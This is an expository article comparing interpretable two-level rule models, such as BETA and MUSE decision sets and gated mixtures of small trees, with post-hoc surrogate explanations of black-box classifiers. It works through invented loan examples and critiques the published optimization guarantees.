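# Interpretable two-level rule models versus post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers

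## What is a two-level rule model, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

A two-level rule model is a classifier that first finds which region of the data a case falls in, then applies a small set of rules or a small decision tree made for that region. A person can in principle read the whole model. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, usually because nobody can follow the model itself. Both approaches are meant to help lenders, doctors and judges, who use classifiers when making decisions about people and need to know what a prediction is based on before they act on it.

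A classifier gives each case one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here work on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or debt. Another column holds the true label, which the classifier has to predict. A tutorial for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, uses such a table from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Each row is a homeowner who applied for a line of credit secured on their house. The label is "Bad" for anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on payments at least once in 24 months, and "Good" for the rest. A learning algorithm looks for a function of the features that reproduces these labels and also works on applicants outside the table.

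### The parts of a rule model

The smallest part of a two-level rule model is a predicate, a test on one feature, such as "age is at least 50". A rule joins predicates with "and" and assigns a label. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a rule from a medical dataset that assigns the label "lung cancer" to a patient who has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50.

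A decision set is an unordered collection of such rules, and a reader can interpret each one on its own. A decision list chains its rules with "else if", so each rule applies only when all the earlier ones don't. To interpret the tenth rule, a reader must also negate the conditions of the previous nine. In the list that Lakkaraju and her co-authors print beside their decision set, the third line predicts diabetes for people of 60 or more whose body-mass index passes a threshold. Because it applies only to patients who matched neither of the first two lines, it has two further, unstated conditions. The patient must not combine respiratory illness, smoking and an age of 50 or more, and must not have a marked risk of depression.

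Each internal node of a decision tree compares a feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a label. A small tree for loans might split applicants at a debt of 60% of their credit limit and then split the low-debt branch by missed payments. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) points out that every path from the top to a leaf can be read as one if-then rule. Every case reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, whereas in a decision set a case may satisfy two rules with different labels, or no rule.

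A decision set therefore needs a tie-breaking function for cases that match more than one rule and a default label for cases that match none. In the experiments in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, one or the other determined the label in 14% to 22% of cases.

### A small loan model

The following invented model approves or refuses loans. "Debt" means the applicant's credit-card balance as a percentage of the credit limit. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (Hind, Wei and Zhang, 2020) counts a balance of up to 40% as low debt and one between 40% and 60% as medium, and the model uses the same thresholds.

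| Outer condition | Inner rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history under 5 years | A1: debt at most 40%, and no missed payment in the past year | Approve |
| Credit history under 5 years | A2: debt above 60% | Refuse |
| Credit history of 5 years or more | B1: debt at most 60% | Approve |
| Credit history of 5 years or more | B2: debt above 60%, and a missed payment in the past year | Refuse |
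| No rule applies | Default | Refuse |

The outer level is the pair of conditions on credit history. Under each sits an inner model, here a decision set of two rules. Three applicants, none of whom has missed a payment, show how it runs:

- Ana has an 8-year history and a debt of 50%. Her history puts her under the B rules, she satisfies B1, and the model approves her.
- Ben has a 3-year history and a debt of 70%. He falls under the A rules, satisfies A2, and gets a refusal.
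- Chloe has a 3-year history and a debt of 50%. She also falls under the A rules, but her debt is too high for A1 and too low for A2. No rule covers her, so she gets the default, a refusal.

Ben and Chloe are both refused, but for different reasons. Ben matches a rule about people with short histories and heavy debts, which the lender can check against its records. Chloe matches no rule, so she gets the default decision, which somebody set to refusal and could have set to approval. *A Submodular Optimization Approach to Accountable Loan Approval* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a readable rule list that Hyundai Capital Services, a Korean lender, uses to approve loans. Every rule in it is a ground for declining, and an applicant who matches none of them gets the loan. With that default, Chloe would be approved without any change to the four rules above.

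The share of cases that satisfy at least one rule is the rule coverage. It is two out of three here.

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) defines the general form, a two-level decision set, as a set of triples $(q_i, s_i, c_i)$, in which $q_i$ is an outer condition, $s_i$ an inner condition and $c_i$ a label. If a case satisfies both $q_i$ and $s_i$ for exactly one $i$, it receives the label $c_i$. If it satisfies no pair, it receives the default label, and if it satisfies several, a tie-breaking function picks one. The loan model has four triples and needs no tie-breaker, because no applicant can satisfy two of its rules at once. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the structure to explain black boxes, while the loan model is itself a classifier, but the definition applies to both.

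Joining $q_i$ and $s_i$ into one condition flattens the nested form. Rule A1 then becomes "history under 5 years, debt at most 40%, no missed payment". So nesting doesn't increase what the rules can express, and Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) note in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* that two-level decision sets have the same expressive power as flat sets, lists and trees. Nesting does organize the rules, so a loan officer who deals only with new borrowers can read the two A rules and skip the rest.

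The outer level need not consist of if-conditions. It can also be a gate, a function that scores the inner models for each case.

### Two meanings of "two-level"

The phrase "two-level" also has another meaning in the literature, which is easy to confuse with this one. Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov (2016), in *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, use it for two levels of logical operators. The lower level joins predicates with "and" into clauses, and the upper level joins the clauses with "or" (or the other way round). A single clause is a one-level rule. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, give an example: the risk is high if the applicant has fewer than 5 accounts, or has at least 7 accounts and a debt above $1,000. They also observe that an OR of ANDs is an unordered rule set, which predicts the label if any of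 its rules holds.

Hind and colleagues built a more realistic rule set of this kind from the FICO data, which covers about 10,000 applicants. One of its two rules approves applicants with:

- debt of at most 60%
- more than 85% of their credit agreements free of any late payment
- accounts older than 4 years on average
- no late payments in the past 12 months

The other rule approves applicants whose debt is at most 40% and who have had no credit inquiry in two years. Together the rules predict repayment with 71% accuracy. They form a flat rule set, in which an applicant can qualify under either rule. No step assigns applicants to one rule or the other, and a person with low debt may well satisfy both.

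The loan model above has a different structure, a selector over several small models. From here on, "two-level rule model" means only that.

Two-level and nested rule models differ in how their rules are arranged, and the same function can sometimes be written either way. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial gives a learned rule set that predicts "Bad" if the applicant's external risk score (higher is better) is at most 75 and the number of satisfactory accounts is at most 17, or if the score is at most 72 and the number of accounts is above 17. This is an OR of two ANDs. Because the two clauses split all applicants at 17 accounts, it can also be written as a nested model, in which an applicant with 17 accounts or fewer needs a score above 75 to avoid a "Bad" prediction, and an applicant with more accounts needs only a score above 72. Both forms make the same predictions, so both have an accuracy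 of 69.7% on unseen applicants. The nested form makes it easier to see that the model is slightly more lenient with people who have a longer record of repaid credit.

### The same task with a black box

A lender could also train an ensemble of several hundred decision trees on the same table and add up their outputs. Each tree might be readable, but the combined model is a black box because it is too large for anyone to follow. A simple model is also a black box if its owner keeps its workings secret. Guidotti and colleagues' examples include COMPAS, a proprietary commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

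If the ensemble refuses Ben, it outputs only "refuse" and perhaps a probability. To learn more, the lender needs a second method. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) sets out a taxonomy of such methods. It separates local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which describe the whole model's behaviour.

A common local explanation is an attribution, produced by methods such as LIME and SHAP, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For Ben, the scores towards refusal might be +0.30 for his debt, +0.10 for his short history and −0.15 for his clean payment record. He can see from these that debt counted most against him, but not what level of debt would have been acceptable, which he could have read from rule A1.

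A surrogate is a simple model trained to copy the black box's outputs. A global surrogate copies them for all cases, and a local one only for cases close to Ben's. A surrogate can be a small tree or a decision set, including a two-level one, so it can look exactly like the loan model.

Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on a model that is already in use. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes them as useful for auditing and for reviewing past decisions. A readable model provides both kinds of explanation without a second method. The full table of loan rules is the global explanation, and rule B1 is the local explanation of Ana's approval. Global interpretability, the ability to follow how a model treats every possible case, depends on the model's size as well as its form. Lakkaraju and Caruana remark that nobody could call a decision tree with a hundred levels interpretable. *Empowering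 Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) cites evidence that how well people understand a tree depends heavily on the length of its paths and the number of its leaves.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate has two scores that are easy to confuse, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model gives the true label. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as the same calculation with the black box's output in place of the true label.

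Take five past borrowers. The true label is "approve" for those who repaid and "refuse" for those who did not.

| Borrower | True label | Black box | Rule set P | Rule set Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 4 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
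| Accuracy | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fidelity | | | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Rule set P reproduces all of the black box's decisions, including its mistakes. Rule set Q makes no mistakes, so it is a poor account of the black box. An auditor who read Q would not discover that the black box wrongly refused borrower 3. Q is better for making lending decisions, while P is better for finding out how the lender's present system makes them.

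A surrogate can gain or lose accuracy relative to the black box only on cases where their predictions differ, so the gap between their accuracies is at most one minus the fidelity. Rule set Q reaches this limit, with a fidelity of 3/5 and a gap of 2/5.

High fidelity also doesn't show that an explanation reaches its labels the same way as the black box, because fidelity only compares the labels. *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that when features correlate, an explanation can achieve high fidelity while using entirely different features from the black box. For example, if the ensemble relied on an applicant's postcode, and postcode was closely correlated with income, a surrogate built on income could match the ensemble in almost every case without using postcode.

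### When rules are a model and when they are an explanation

Guidotti and colleagues separate two problems. In "transparent box design", the task is to learn a readable classifier from a dataset. In "black box model explanation", the task is to find a readable model that mimics a given black box. Written as a search for a rule set $R$ over cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with true labels $y_i$ and a black box $B$, the simplest versions of the two goals are

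$$\min_R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) \neq y_i] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) \neq B(x_i)].$$

Training an interpretable model and training a post-hoc explanation differ only in the target column, which holds the true labels for the first and the black box's labels for the second. An algorithm written for one goal will therefore often serve the other. Lakkaraju and Caruana relied on this to get baselines for their own explanation method. They trained two existing learners, one for decision sets and one for decision lists, on the black box's labels.

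Changing the target from the true labels to the black box's labels also changes the default label and how ties between rules are broken. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, where the rules are a classifier, the default is the most common true label in the training data, and a tie goes to the rule with the best score against the true labels. In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, the default is the label that the black box most often gives to the uncovered cases, and a tie goes to the rule that agrees with the black box more often.

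The same rules can be a model or an explanation, depending on how people fit and use them. They are a model when someone fits them to true labels and uses them to make decisions. They are an explanation when someone fits them to a black box's outputs and still uses the black box to make decisions. In an intermediate case, a lender fits rules to a black box's outputs and then replaces the black box with them. The rules then become a model because the lender uses them to make decisions, though they may reproduce the black box's errors.

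The difference has practical consequences for an applicant. Suppose Chloe reads the loan table and pays her debt down from 50% to 40%. If the table is the model, she now satisfies A1 and gets the loan. If the table is a surrogate with 90% fidelity, the ensemble still makes the decision, and it may refuse her at 40% or might already have approved her at 50%.

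## How are two-level decision sets built?

A rule learner picks a few rules from a very large number of candidates. It needs a score that weighs a rule set's mistakes against its length, and a search procedure that finds a set with a good score. Researchers first developed both for flat rule sets. BETA (2017) and MUSE (2019), the two methods that build two-level decision sets, inherited most of that design, including some of its problems.

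### Trading errors against length

The two-level Boolean rules of Su, Wei and colleagues, which are flat ORs of ANDs, show the trade in its simplest form. The learner first turns every feature into yes-or-no predicates. It then fixes a number of clauses $R$ and decides, for each predicate $j$ and clause $r$, whether the clause contains the predicate ($w_{j,r}=1$) or not ($w_{j,r}=0$). With true labels $y_i$ and predicted labels $\hat{y}_i$, both 0 or 1, the objective is

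$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \; + \; \theta \sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{j,r}.$$

The first sum counts errors and the second counts predicates. The parameter $\theta$ sets how many errors one predicate counts as. If $\theta$ is 2, an extra predicate is worth including only if it removes more than two errors.

Counting errors treats a near miss the same as a bad one, so Wei and colleagues also give a finer measure. The penalty for each misclassified case is the smallest number of predicates that someone would have to add or delete for the rule to get that case right. The loan model has two approval rules, A1 and B1. If Chloe (3-year history, 50% debt, no missed payment) should have got her loan, deleting the debt condition from A1 would be enough, so the penalty is 1. A borrower with a 3-year history, 70% debt and a missed payment fails two predicates in each rule, so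 the penalty is 2 if that borrower should also have got a loan.

The learner can then improve one clause at a time by holding the others fixed, setting aside the positive cases they already cover, and refitting the chosen clause to the remaining cases. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the rules for telescope data contained 11.4 predicates on average and misclassified 17.4% of unseen cases. C5.0, a standard tree learner, misclassified 14.1% but used 366.7 predicates. On data about liver patients, the learner kept no predicates and gave everyone the same label. Its error rate was 28.6%, compared with 30.5% for C5.0, which used 45.5 predicates.

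A rule of this kind describes only one label, and everyone who matches none of its clauses gets the other. In *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) object to this feature in similar models because explaining a negative prediction requires negating every rule.

### What Interpretable Decision Sets added

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju and colleagues write rules for every label and also score how the rules relate to one another. Their method starts by mining candidates with Apriori, an algorithm that lists every conjunction of predicates that enough cases satisfy (here 1% of the data). Apriori begins with single predicates and extends only the frequent ones, since adding a predicate can never increase the number of matching cases. The learner pairs each conjunction with each label and selects a subset of the pairs. Its score is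 a weighted sum of seven rewards:

- few rules
- few predicates
- little overlap between rules with the same label
- little overlap between rules with different labels
- at least one rule for every label
- few cases that a rule labels wrongly
- many cases that some rule labels correctly

The overlap terms were the main novelty. When two rules match the same case, a reader can't tell the outcome from either rule alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the score's terms by removing them, using about 150,000 patient records. Without the overlap terms, the measured overlap rose from 0.09 to 0.16. Without the terms for few rules and few predicates, the average rule grew from 3.17 predicates to 6.88. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), also rose, from 61.2 to 63.6. Keeping the rules short therefore lowered the AUC by about two and a half points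 on this dataset.

The score is also submodular, which means that adding a rule to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Cover has this property. For example, a new rule about heavy debts covers fewer new cases if the set already has a similar rule. Maximizing a submodular score exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, but the search in *Interpretable Decision Sets* is proven to reach at least about 2/5 of the best possible score.

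The method has been awkward to use in practice. Filip and Kliegr (2019) reimplemented it in *PyIDS* and made it much faster. The original datasets are not public, however, and on open datasets of similar size both their code and the original required a prohibitive amount of computation. Repeated runs could return quite different rule sets. They also found the weights hard to set by hand because the seven terms have different scales. Yu and colleagues report that the method was clearly outperformed by a 2018 method based on SAT solvers, which are programs that search for variable values that make a logical formula true.

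### Nesting the rules

Lakkaraju and Caruana introduced BETA in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), and Lakkaraju and colleagues developed it into MUSE in 2019. Both methods explain a black-box classifier, so they fit the triples $(q, s, c)$ of outer condition, inner condition and label to the classifier's outputs.

The learner has two lists of candidate conjunctions, $ND$ for outer conditions and $DL$ for inner ones. Unless a user intervenes, both are the same Apriori list, again with a 1% threshold. Any outer candidate can combine with any inner candidate and any label, so a list of 1,000 conjunctions and two labels gives two million possible rules. The 1% threshold applies to the outer and inner conditions separately, so a rule that joins two common conditions may still match very few people, or nobody.

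The loan table can serve as an example if we now treat it as a surrogate for a lender's black box. We also add two applicants, Dev and Ella, to the earlier three.

| Applicant | History | Debt | Missed payment | Matching rule | Rule's label | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 years | 50% | No | B1 | Approve | Approve |
| Ben | 3 years | 70% | No | A2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chloe | 3 years | 50% | No | None | | Approve |
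| Dev | 10 years | 80% | Yes | B2 | Refuse | Approve |
| Ella | 2 years | 30% | No | A1 | Approve | Approve |

BETA and MUSE measure a rule set in eight ways:

| Measure | What it counts | Loan table |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Cases that match a rule but get a different label from the black box, added up over the rules | 1 (Dev) |
| Rule overlap | Cases that match both rules of a pair, added up over all ordered pairs | 0 |
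| Cover | Cases that match at least one rule | 4 |
| Size | Rules | 4 |
| Number of predicates | Predicates in all rules, with the outer condition counted again for each rule | 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| Maximum width | Predicates in the longest single condition, outer or inner | 2 |
| Outer conditions | Distinct outer conditions | 2 |
| Feature overlap | Features that an outer and an inner condition share, added up over all such pairs | 0 |

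The overlap would be 2 if the table also had a rule refusing everyone with a long history and a missed payment. Dev would match both that rule and B2, and the sum counts this pair of rules twice, once in each order.

Disagreement ignores cases that match no rule, so it is not the same as one minus fidelity. Chloe matches no rule and doesn't add to disagreement, although the table's default label for her is "refuse" and the black box's label is "approve". With that default, fidelity is 3 out of 5. MUSE would change the default to the black box's most common label among cases that match no rule. Chloe is the only such case, so the default would become "approve" and fidelity would rise to 4 out of 5.

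### The objective

Three of the measures have hard caps. In the MUSE experiments a rule set could have at most 20 rules, 7 predicates in any one condition and 5 outer conditions. The other five measures go into a weighted sum. Cover is already a reward, but the other four are costs, so the method subtracts each from a large constant to get a reward that stays above zero. Write $N$ for the number of cases, $W$ for the width of the longest candidate and $K = |ND| \times |DL|$ for the number of candidate pairs. The objective is then

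$$\max_{R} \; \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i f_i(R),$$

with

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 2WK - \text{number of predicates}\\
f_2 &= WK - \text{feature overlap}\\
f_3 &= NK^2 - \text{rule overlap}\\
f_4 &= \text{cover}\\
f_5 &= NK - \text{disagreement}.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the only candidates are the two outer and four inner conditions in the loan table. Then $K = 8$, $W = 2$ and $N = 5$, and the five rewards are 22, 16, 320, 4 and 39. With every weight at 1, the loan table scores 401. An empty rule set covers nobody but has no penalties, so it scores 32 + 16 + 320 + 0 + 40 = 408. The learner would therefore select the empty set over the loan table. Raising the weight on cover to 10 reverses the order, with 437 for the loan table and 408 for the empty set.

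The result depends heavily on the weights. MUSE starts them all at 100 and lowers them one by one, checking the result on a sample of 5% of the data. It stops lowering a weight when, for example, the rules cover less than 95% of the sample or more than 5% of the sample matches several rules.

### Letting the user choose the regions

A doctor may want to know how a model treats patients who smoke and don't exercise. In MUSE, the doctor names those two features, and the learner removes from $ND$ every conjunction that uses any other feature. The outer conditions can then use only smoking and exercise, while the inner conditions can still use any feature. The penalty on feature overlap makes the learner less likely to reuse the chosen features in the inner conditions, but it can't rule this out because it is only a weighted term.

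A loan officer who asked about missed payments could get this version of the loan table:

| Outer condition | Inner rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | History under 5 years, debt at most 40% | Approve |
| No missed payment | History of 5 years or more, debt at most 60% | Approve |
| Missed payment | History of 5 years or more, debt at most 60% | Approve |
| No rule applies | Default | Refuse |

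It labels every possible applicant the same way as the original table with its default of "refuse". But the officer can now see at once that a missed payment rules out approval for people with short histories and doesn't affect the others.

Choosing the regions and the inner rules together also seems to help. Lakkaraju and colleagues picked features at random to imitate users. They then compared MUSE with a simpler procedure that learns a separate rule set for every combination of the features' values. At equal fidelity, MUSE used 22% fewer rules than this procedure did when the procedure used the learner from *Interpretable Decision Sets*.

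### Searching by deletion and exchange

Two million candidate rules have far too many subsets to check. BETA and MUSE use a local search from Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. With $k$ caps and $n$ candidate rules, it works as follows:

1. Start with the single rule that has the highest score.
2. Delete a rule if that multiplies the score by at least $1 + \delta/n^4$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.
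3. Or add a new rule and drop up to $k$ old ones, if the result respects all the caps and improves the score by the same factor.
4. When no such step remains, store the rule set, remove its rules from the candidates and start again. After $k+1$ rounds, return the best stored set.

Steps 2 and 3 require a minimum improvement so that the search doesn't go through an enormous number of tiny gains. In the original algorithm, step 3 can also add a rule without dropping any. The pseudocode in both the BETA and MUSE papers omits this option, and a program that followed it literally could never build a set of more than one rule. The published explanations have several rules, so the omission is probably an error in the write-up.

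### Does the guarantee hold?

Both papers claim that the search reaches about one fifth of the best possible score. The claim rests on a theorem by Lee and colleagues. For a non-negative submodular score and $k$ caps that are all matroids, their algorithm reaches at least

$$\frac{1}{k+2+\frac{1}{k}+\epsilon}$$

of the optimum, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes. With three caps that is just under 3/16, or about 19%. Both papers call this the best known guarantee, but *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) already cites an improved bound, which comes to about 22% for three caps.

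The larger problem is the condition that the caps be matroids. A cap is a matroid if it allows the empty set, allows every subset of an allowed set, and satisfies the exchange axiom: whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the cap. A limit of 20 rules is a matroid, because a set with fewer rules than another allowed set has room for one more. The limit on width is also a matroid, since it only removes long conditions from the candidates.

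The cap on outer conditions does not satisfy the axiom. With a cap of one in the loan example, the set {A1} is allowed, and so is the larger set {B1, B2}, because both of its rules are for applicants with long histories. But adding either B1 or B2 to {A1} gives two outer conditions. The cap of five from the experiments fails in the same way if one set has five rules under five different outer conditions and the other has six rules that all share a sixth. In its appendix, the MUSE paper checks the axiom for the number of rules and asserts that the other two caps satisfy it "similarly".

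This invalidates the guarantee as well as its proof. Suppose the score is cover and the cap on outer conditions is one. Four small regions hold 101 people each, and in each region a single inner condition covers everyone. A fifth region holds 2,000 people, and covering them all takes 20 inner conditions that cover 100 people each. The search starts with the best single rule, which covers 101 people. Swapping it for a rule in the large region would lower the cover to 100, and adding such a rule would exceed the cap, so the search stops. The three later rounds end the same way. The search returns a cover of 101, about 5% of the possible 2,000 and well below the theorem's bound of about 375.

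The score itself also has a smaller fault. As printed, the feature overlap term compares each outer condition with the inner conditions of all the rules, including those in other regions. The first rule with a new outer condition therefore incurs a penalty that later rules with the same outer condition can avoid. A rule may then add more to the score of a larger set than to that of a smaller one, which violates submodularity. Comparing each outer condition only with the inner conditions paired with it would fix this.

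The cap also has a partial remedy. If a user chooses five or fewer outer conditions before the search, the cap has no effect. For example, a user might choose smoking and exercise and accept the four combinations of yes and no as the regions. Only the limit on the number of rules then remains, and with the repaired score the theorem guarantees about one quarter of the optimum for those regions. Without a user's choice, one could run the search for every possible group of five outer conditions, but 1,000 candidates have about 8 trillion such groups.

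Even a valid guarantee would be weak, because of the constants in the objective. In the loan example with a weight of 10 on cover, no rule set can score above 458, and the empty set scores 408, which is at least 89% of the optimum. With realistic numbers of candidates, the constants are far larger than the rules' effect on the score, so the empty set easily exceeds one fifth of the optimum unless the weight on cover is enormous. The constants can't simply be removed, because the theorem requires a score that never falls below zero. The 2/5 bound in *Interpretable Decision Sets* has the same weakness. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether BETA and MUSE produce good explanations.

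### Fidelity on the depression data

The main test used health records of about 33,000 people, each labelled as depressed or healthy. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a five-layer neural network on these records and explained it with MUSE and three other methods. Two were the rule learners *Interpretable Decision Sets* and Bayesian Decision Lists. The third was a variant of LIME with a small decision set in place of each local linear model.

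MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the methods it was compared with needed at least 20 to match it. Lakkaraju and Caruana had reported about 85% for BETA at the same rule length as MUSE, on what appears to be the same data and type of network. When compared by number of rules instead, MUSE tied for first with *Interpretable Decision Sets*, so its advantage on this test was shorter rules. MUSE's rules covered 95% to 98% of cases and overlapped in 1% to 2%, so the default and the tie-break mattered little.

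At 80% fidelity, the explanation gives a different label from the network for about 6,600 of the 33,000 people. How good that is depends on how balanced the labels are. If the network called 80% of people healthy, an explanation with no rules and "healthy" as its default would do equally well. A rule with ten predicates is also long, at four times the average in the loan table. In the accompanying user studies, people nevertheless answered questions about the network faster and more accurately with MUSE than with the rival rule learners.

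### Fitting the same objective to true labels

These results don't measure how well a two-level decision set works as a classifier, because BETA and MUSE were only used to copy a black box. To build a classifier with the same method, one would replace the black box's labels with the true ones. Disagreement would then count cases where a rule contradicts the true label. Cover, overlap and the length measures would stay the same, because they don't depend on labels.

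The best rule set may well be different, however. Suppose Dev did fail to repay an earlier loan. Rule B2 refuses him, which disagrees with the black box but matches his true label. Measured against true labels, the loan table's disagreement would drop from 1 to 0 without any change to the rules.

True labels are also harder to fit than a black box's outputs. If a black box always gives the same output for the same input, enough rules can in principle copy it perfectly. But of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other may not, and no rule set can be right about both. A learner that adds rules to fit such cases is fitting noise, so its accuracy has to be measured on applicants outside its training data. The builder of a surrogate can also invent new applicants and label them with the black box, which can't be done with true labels because an invented applicant has no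 repayment record.

### Later work

BETA and MUSE are now mainly of historical interest as algorithms, and most later work has been on flat rule sets. Some of this work drops the mined candidates. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, argue that mining restricts the search in advance and can keep a learner from finding the best model. They train a small neural network in which each first-layer unit corresponds to one rule and the output unit joins the rules with "or". After training, the network converts directly into a flat rule set.

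Other researchers look for provably optimal rule sets. Yu and colleagues use a SAT solver to minimize the total number of predicates and labels instead of the number of rules, since two rules of 80 conditions each are harder to read than four rules of 10. The solver can prove that no smaller rule set fits the training data perfectly, which is a much stronger guarantee than reaching a fraction of an inflated score. A second version allows some errors in order to get a smaller set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also describes a 2025 method for larger datasets that generates rules only as they are needed. Finding the best next rule is NP-hard, so the method uses a fast tree-based shortcut. Its output is a weighted sum of rules, so a reader has to add up weights as well as check conditions. According to the survey, optimal decision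 trees have received more sustained attention than any other readable model of this type.

Recent papers still address the older concerns. *MOSS* (2025) optimizes the stability of rule sets together with other goals, and *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) builds on the literature about submodular scores. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) suggests that overlap between rules with conflicting labels is why earlier research did not rigorously define an explanation for a decision set's prediction. BETA and MUSE only penalize overlap, so their rule sets can still contain such conflicts.

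The rule surrogate in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) is the closest recent model to the nested form. Its outer level is a set of features, and its inner level is a collection of boxes, each of which gives a range for every feature in the set. The boxes for one feature set are built so that they never overlap, so a case falls into at most one of them. If it falls into none, the system updates its rules, where MUSE would apply a default label. But the outer level is less readable, because a local explanation of the black box's prediction determines which feature set a case belongs to. A person can't find the right boxes from the case's own values, the way Ana could by looking up the length of her credit history.

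## How can a gate choose among small decision trees?

BETA and MUSE use if-conditions as the outer level, whereas a gate scores the inner models for each case. It then uses the model with the highest score or averages all the models' predictions, weighted by score. Because a score can combine several features, a gate can draw boundaries that a short list of conditions can't, but the reader has to follow some arithmetic as well as the rules. Most gated models are classifiers fit to true labels rather than explanations of a black box.

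### Mixtures of experts

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a system of many separate neural networks, called experts, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. On a vowel-recognition task, the training procedure split the problem into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) arranged several gates in a tree and developed a training method that later versions adapt.

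With a single gate, expert $j$ gets a score $s_j$ and a gate value $g_j$:

$$s_j(x) = \theta_j^{\top} x, \qquad g_j(x) = \frac{e^{s_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}}.$$

Here $x$ lists the features of a case, plus a 1 so that each score can include a constant, and $\theta_j$ holds the gate's weights for expert $j$. The second formula, the softmax, makes the gate values positive numbers that add up to 1.

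The loan model can have a gate too. Suppose two small trees, A and B, replace the A rules and the B rules. Tree A's score is 0 for every applicant, and tree B's score is the applicant's credit history in years minus a tenth of the debt percentage.

| Applicant | History | Debt | Score of B | Gate value of A | Gate value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 years | 50% | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 3 years | 70% | −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
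| Chloe | 3 years | 50% | −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Dev | 10 years | 80% | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Ella | 2 years | 30% | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The higher gate value puts all five on the same side as the old if-conditions did. But someone with a 6-year history and 70% debt now goes to tree A, whereas the old table put everyone with 5 years or more under the B rules. With this gate, an applicant needs another year of history to reach tree B for every ten additional points of debt, a rule that a single threshold on history can't express.

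Jordan and Jacobs point out that the size of the weights determines how sharp the boundary is. If we multiply both weights in the loan gate by ten, the boundary doesn't move, but Ella's gate value for tree B drops from 0.27 to below 0.0001. With weights close to zero, the gate would average the two trees almost equally for everyone.

They preferred soft boundaries because dividing the data leaves each expert with fewer cases, which makes its estimates vary more from one sample to the next. A soft boundary lets a nearby case count partly towards both experts, so each has more data to learn from.

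### Why interpretability calls for hard gating

Soft gating makes individual decisions harder to explain than hard gating does. Suppose Ella's leaf in tree A gives her a 60% probability of repaying, her leaf in tree B gives her 20%, and the lender approves anyone with at least 50%. Soft gating takes a weighted average of the two, 0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.49, so the lender refuses her. Hard gating uses only tree A, so the lender approves her. The lender would have to show Ella two trees and two gate values to explain the refusal, but only one path through tree A and why she was in that tree's region to explain the approval.

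The gate's reason for choosing a tree has to be readable as well. In the extreme case, each expert is a tree with no splits, which gives everyone the same label, so the gate makes the whole decision. If the gate is a neural network, such a model is a black box despite its simple experts.

Hard gating also simplifies the arithmetic. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a reader can find which expert handles a case by comparing the scores directly, without computing exponentials.

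### Putting decision trees into the mixture

The usual training methods for mixtures adjust the experts in small steps, which requires predictions that change smoothly with each expert's parameters. A decision tree's predictions don't change smoothly, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes none of them but sometimes changes several at once.

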